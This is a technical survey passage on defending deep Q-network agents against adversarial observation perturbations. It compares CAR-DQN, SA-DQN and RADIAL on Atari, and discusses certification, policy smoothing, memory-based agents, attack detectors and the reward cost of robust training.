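SA-DQN and RADIAL balance the usual objective against a separate one for robustness. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that the two goals don't have to conflict. They assume that an allowed perturbation never turns an input into one with a different correct action. Under this assumption, an agent with the true Q-values would choose correctly on every altered input, and the best policy without an attack would also be the best one under attack.

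Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary DQNs to how training measures error. A network can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in many narrow regions. If these regions lie within $\epsilon$ of nearly every input, the agent plays almost perfectly until an attacker shifts its input into one. They construct a decision problem in which this happens no matter how small the average error is. If the largest error is small enough, only states close to a boundary where the best action changes remain vulnerable.

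Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore trains on the worst error near each stored state:

$$e_i=\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\Big|\,r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_i,a';\theta^-)-Q(\hat s,a_i;\theta)\Big|,\qquad L=\sum_i w_i e_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{e_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{e_j/\lambda}}$$

In the first worked example of a Bellman error, the target was 0.792 and the estimate 0.50. If a perturbation can move the estimate anywhere between 0.30 and 0.70, CAR-DQN trains on an error of 0.492 instead of 0.292. The weights $w_i$ give more influence to the transitions with the largest errors in the batch, and a small $\lambda$ makes this effect stronger.

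As evidence for the theory, Li and colleagues compare CAR-DQN with agents that minimise average or squared errors. In RoadRunner, the agent that minimised average errors scored 43,795 normally and 0 under PGD, while CAR-DQN scored 49,500 and 48,230. But CAR-DQN differs from that agent both in how it weights transitions and in training on perturbed inputs. In another test, they kept the perturbed inputs but weighted all transitions equally, and the agent still scored 40,890 normally and 36,760 under PGD. Most of the protection therefore came from the perturbed inputs, with a smaller gain from the weights. An agent trained on only the worst transition in each batch scored about 25,000, lower than with either equal weights or CAR-DQN's weights.

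The assumption about correct actions is reasonable when the attacker changes pixels by only one grey level, because every object stays where it was. It fails if the attacker can make two situations with different best actions look alike, as in the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues.

### Atari scores with and without an attack

The table uses results from *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, a 2025 extension of the work on CAR-DQN. All three defences use bounds rather than PGD in training, with perturbations limited to 1/255. Each score under attack is the lower of two 50-episode averages, one under ten-step PGD and the other under MinBest. MinBest is an attack in the style of Huang and colleagues that lowers the probability of the best action.

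| Agent | Attack limit | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | no attack | 21.0 | 33.9 | 1,317 | 41,492 |
| | 1/255 | −21.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | no attack | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,236 | 46,372 |
| | 1/255 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,232 | 44,960 |
| | 5/255 | −19.6 | 27.7 | 1,030 | 3,074 |
| RADIAL | no attack | 21.0 | 33.1 | 1,342 | 46,224 |
| | 1/255 | 21.0 | 33.3 | 1,342 | 45,990 |
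| | 5/255 | 4.9 | 29.0 | 733 | 23,248 |
| CAR-DQN | no attack | 21.0 | 33.2 | 1,350 | 49,398 |
| | 1/255 | 21.0 | 33.2 | 1,347 | 47,526 |
| | 5/255 | 21.0 | 27.6 | 1,191 | 15,592 |

At the limit used in training, all three defences kept nearly all of the agent's score. At five times that limit, CAR-DQN did best in Pong and BankHeist and RADIAL did best in RoadRunner, while SA-DQN's score collapsed in Pong and RoadRunner.

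The defence's method of finding perturbations also affected its scores. When SA-DQN used PGD instead of bounds, it scored 20,482 on RoadRunner under a PGD attack at 1/255 and 0 at 3/255. CAR-DQN lost less from the same change, scoring 43,286 and 25,740.

These scores may be too optimistic, because the two attacks often give very different results for the same agent. At 5/255, RADIAL scored a perfect 21.0 in Pong under PGD but only 4.9 under MinBest, while SA-DQN scored 3,074 in RoadRunner under PGD and 12,324 under MinBest. Both attacks push the agent away from its preferred action without accounting for later steps, so an attacker that plans ahead could do more damage. RADIAL's slightly higher Freeway score under attack also suggests that these attacks are weak. Oikarinen and colleagues saw similar increases and attribute them to the weakness of untargeted attacks, which sometimes replace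 an action with a better one.

The agents that Li and colleagues trained also had no frame stack. Each decision depended on a single 84 by 84 image, so an attacker who altered the newest frame controlled the whole input, which contained no earlier perturbations. A standard DQN receives four such frames at once, and the perturbations in them can reinforce one another. The table doesn't show how well the defences would protect a standard DQN.

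### Guarantees for actions and guarantees for the score

A defender with bounds on the Q-values can sometimes prove that no perturbation within the limit will change an action. The proof holds whenever the lower bound for the best action is above the upper bounds for all the others. The action certification rate is the share of steps with such a proof. SA-DQN reached 100% in Pong. If every action in a game is certified, no perturbation within the limit can change the score.

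A rate below 100% guarantees much less than it may seem to. At 98%, a game of 2,000 steps has about 40 steps where the attack might succeed, and Sun and colleagues needed only two or three well-timed wrong moves to make an agent lose the ball. A single changed action can also take the agent into states where fewer of its actions have a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for most tasks, researchers cannot certify the reward the way they certify a classifier's accuracy.

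A low certification rate doesn't prove that an agent is weak. When CAR-DQN trained with PGD, it kept most of its score under attack in RoadRunner but had a certification rate of 0, probably because its bounds were too wide to prove anything. A high rate doesn't mean that an agent plays well, either. In Freeway, SA-DQN had the highest rate of the three defences but the lowest normal score. This is possible because a guarantee that an action won't change also covers bad actions.

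Finding the worst possible score requires following every sequence of actions that the attacker might cause. With two possible actions at each of 40 steps, there are about a trillion sequences. Oikarinen and colleagues propose a shortcut called Greedy Worst-Case Reward. At each step, they list the actions that the bounds can't rule out, make the agent take the one with the lowest Q-value, and continue from there. In a Freeway test small enough to search exhaustively, the shortcut and the exhaustive search agreed at three perturbation limits and in 37 of 40 episodes at two others.

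In RoadRunner, an SA-DQN agent scored 44,300 under PGD at 1/255, but its greedy worst-case reward was 0. RADIAL scored 44,445 and 45,770 on the same two measures. The zero shows that SA-DQN's score of 44,300 is far from guaranteed, but it doesn't prove that a real attack could do so much damage, because the bounds may include actions that no perturbation can trigger.

### Policy smoothing and attackers that adapt

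Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly, and allow individual actions to change. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before acting. Suppose that without an attack it reaches a return of at least $\tau$ with probability $p$. If the squared $L_2$ sizes of the attacker's perturbations add up to no more than $B^2$ over the whole episode, then

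$$P_{\text{att}}(R\ge\tau)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $p$ is 0.95 and $B$ equals $\sigma$, the agent still reaches the target at least 74% of the time.

Similar guarantees already existed for image classifiers, where the attacker chooses a perturbation before the classifier draws any noise. In a game, the attacker can watch how the noise affected the agent's earlier actions and adjust its next perturbation. Kumar and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds. The agent draws new noise at every step, equally strong in all directions, so the limit on the damage depends on the total size of the perturbations and not on how the attacker spreads or aims them. Adapting may help an attacker in a particular game, but the damage stays within the bound even if the attacker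 knows about the defence.

The guarantee is limited by its budget $B$, which covers the total change across all steps. A change of 1/255 to every pixel of one 84 by 84 frame has an $L_2$ norm of 0.33. Repeating it for 1,000 steps gives a total $B$ of about 10.4, so $\sigma$ would also have to be about 10 to give the 74% guarantee, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No agent could play through that much noise. The guarantee can therefore be useful for brief or very faint attacks, but not for the attacks in the table above.

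### What an agent can work out from the past

An attack on observations leaves the game itself unchanged, so the true state still follows from the previous one. An agent that knows the rules can keep a set $C_t$ of the states it might really be in:

$$C_t=\{\,s' : s' \text{ can follow some } s\in C_{t-1} \text{ after } a_{t-1},\ \text{and } \tilde o_t\in B(s')\,\}$$

Here $\tilde o_t$ is the altered observation. The first condition uses the agent's memory, and the second uses the limit on the attack.

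Suppose the ball in Pong moves two pixels to the right at each step, and the attacker can display it up to one pixel from its true position. The ball is at 10, but the agent sees it at 11, so from the agent's view it could be at 10, 11 or 12. One step later, it must be at 12, 13 or 14. If the attacker shows it at 11 again, only the true position, 12, fits both observations. Showing it at 12 would leave two possible positions, 12 and 13. To keep all three possible, the attacker has to show it at 13, with the same error as before. Using past observations doesn't always let the agent identify the true position, but it limits the attacker to false observations that are consistent with each other.

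Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to show how much memory can help an agent. The attacker can display any state in place of any other, so the observations are useless. No memoryless policy is best from every starting state. An agent that picks actions at random has an expected return of 50. One that always takes the first action gets 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1.

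An agent that counts its steps can do much better. With the transitions that Zhang and colleagues give, taking the second action twice leads to state 2 from any starting state. From there, the first action earns a point at every step. This agent misses at most the first two points, so with $\gamma=0.99$ its return is at least $0.99^2\times100\approx98$, whatever the attacker shows it. This works only because the game is predictable and the agent knows its rules.

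### Recurrent and belief-based agents

A DQN isn't given the rules of its game, but a recurrent network can learn to extract useful information from earlier observations. Russo and Proutiere point out that an attack makes the victim's task partially observable, and recurrent Q-networks were designed for such tasks. The learned attack reduced the performance of their recurrent agents less than that of ordinary DQNs, much less in MountainCar and slightly less in Cartpole. But the attacker had no access to the network's memory, and the advantage might shrink against one that could reconstruct it.

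*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* tests whether memory protects an agent from an attacker trained to exploit that agent. The agent and the attacker train in turn, so each adapts to the other. Agents with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, could be more robust than agents without one. This is better evidence that memory helps against an adapting attacker, but the agents were trained with PPO on simulated walking tasks and were not DQNs.

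Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use the past more explicitly. Their agent estimates which true states fit its history and then chooses the action with the best worst case among them:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\;\min_{s\in C_t}Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the ball could be above or below the paddle. Moving up is worth 1.0 if the ball is above and 0.2 if it is below, while staying still is worth 0.6 either way. An ordinary DQN moves up if the ball appears to be above. The pessimistic agent stays still unless its history rules out the ball being below. Without a memory, it would have to be cautious far more often.

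For images, the set of possible states is too large to list, so Sun and Zheng use a diffusion model to remove perturbations and propose realistic alternatives. They report strong results against attacks that defeat earlier defences. But being cautious about the states in its estimate of $C_t$ protects the agent only if the true state is among them. The diffusion-guided attack of November 2025 exploits this kind of weakness by producing false images that look realistic and fit the preceding frames.

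Memory also has a drawback, because false observations enter it too, and a recurrent network may retain their effects much longer than a frame stack would.

### Detecting an attack

An agent can use its past to raise an alarm instead of correcting the observation. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, train a model to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions. The agent computes its action probabilities twice, once from the observed frame and once from the predicted frame $\hat o_t$, and raises the alarm if they differ by more than a threshold $h$:

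$$\big\lVert \pi(\cdot\mid \tilde o_t)-\pi(\cdot\mid\hat o_t)\big\rVert_1>h$$

During an attack, the agent can act on the predicted frame. In five Atari games, this defence detected attacks and preserved rewards better than the methods it was compared with, most of which came from image classification.

The method assumes that a perturbation designed for the agent doesn't also mislead the prediction model. An attacker who knows about the detector can target both networks. The attacker can also alter every frame from the start, so that the model predicts from altered frames. Tekgul found that known defences were less effective against universal perturbations, which alter every frame.

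Tekgul's own detector monitors the agent's actions rather than the images. It records how often each action follows each other action in normal play, then measures how far the current episode departs from that pattern. Tekgul reports that it detected all the known perturbations, including the universal ones. The detector is suited to attacks that disrupt most decisions, especially those that keep pushing the agent towards the same action.

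It should be much less sensitive to a few well-chosen attacks. Two changed actions in 1,000 steps directly affect at most four of the 999 pairs of consecutive actions, well within the variation expected between normal games. If the attack makes the agent lose, the alarm may come too late to help. An attacker who knows the normal pattern could also choose wrong actions that preserve it.

No detector of this kind can catch an ideal illusory attack, which keeps the probabilities of observations and actions the same as in normal play. But meeting that condition restricts the attacker, so a detector can reduce the damage even when it never raises an alarm.

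False alarms are also a practical problem. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of frames would raise about 20 false alarms in a game of 2,000 steps. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces this number but gives the attacker more time.

### Defended agents under newer attacks

Defended DQNs scored between −8.2 and −10.2 in Pong under the transformer attack from February 2026, while the best defences in the table above kept a score of 21. Differences in the perturbation limits may explain much of this gap. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* limits the $L_2$ norm of each perturbation to 1.5, which is about 4.6 times the norm of a one-level change to every pixel of a single frame, or 2.3 times for a full stack. An $L_2$ limit also lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot, which a defence trained with an $L_\infty$ limit of 1/255 doesn't cover.

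The results therefore show that the defences don't protect against every attack of moderate size, but not that an attacker with memory can defeat a defence while staying within the limit that defence was trained for.

Korkmaz found that perturbations from ordinary agents also harm agents trained to resist attacks, which is another reason for caution. Good results against PGD at one limit are evidence only about that kind of perturbation.

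### The price of robustness

The Atari scores support Li and colleagues' claim that a DQN can be robust without playing worse. Without an attack, CAR-DQN outscored the ordinary DQN in two of the four games. CAR-DQN started from a standard network that had already trained for 6 million steps and then trained for another 4.5 million, which may explain some of its lead.

For algorithms that learn action probabilities directly, robust training can reduce reward in the absence of attacks by much more. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker they could find, in four simulated walking and running tasks. The last column of the table, calculated from their averages, gives the share of episodes that would have to be under the worst of six attacks before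 the robust agent earned more reward overall than the ordinary one.

| Task | Ordinary agent, no attack / worst attack | Robust agent, no attack / worst attack | Break-even share of attacked episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 74% |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 44% |

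If attacks are rare, the robust agents are a poor choice on average, though they may be worthwhile where a single bad episode would be very harmful. RADIAL's break-even share in Freeway, calculated the same way from its score at 1/255, is only about 2%.

Li, Lv and colleagues think robustness and high reward are compatible in principle. In their account, a strong attacker changes the training problem so that gradient steps get stuck at policies that are robust but earn little reward. Their remedy, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training and consistently did better than training against the strongest attacker. The three DQN defences do this more simply, by gradually raising the perturbation limit from 0 to 1/255 over the first few million steps.

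*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, adjusts the strength separately for each situation. Its example is an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. In open ground, the agent can recover from a severe perturbation, but on the bridge the same perturbation makes success impossible, so the agent never receives the reward from which it could learn. The paper therefore requires every training attack to leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the achievable return within reach:

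$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q_{\text{normal}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

Each term is the best return an agent could achieve if it adapted to the corresponding attack. If the normal value is 10 and the worst attack reduces it to 2, an $\alpha$ of 0.3 allows only attacks that leave a value of at least 4.4.

A lower $\alpha$ also makes the agent more cautious. When the attacks leave values close to this minimum, the agent switches to a safer action if the worst-case gain is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in normal play. For each point of normal return lost, the worst-case return must rise by more than about 0.43 points at an $\alpha$ of 0.3, and by more than four points at 0.8.

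In practice, the attacker doesn't know these values. It picks a direction for the perturbation, and a learned estimate of the return determines how large the perturbation can be. Agents trained with intermediate values of $\alpha$ withstood a wide range of perturbation sizes, still played well without an attack, and did better than agents trained with a fixed or random perturbation size. Behzadan and Munir's DQNs recovered when the attacker perturbed up to 40% of observations but not when it perturbed 80% or more, perhaps partly because the heavier attacks left too little reward to learn from.
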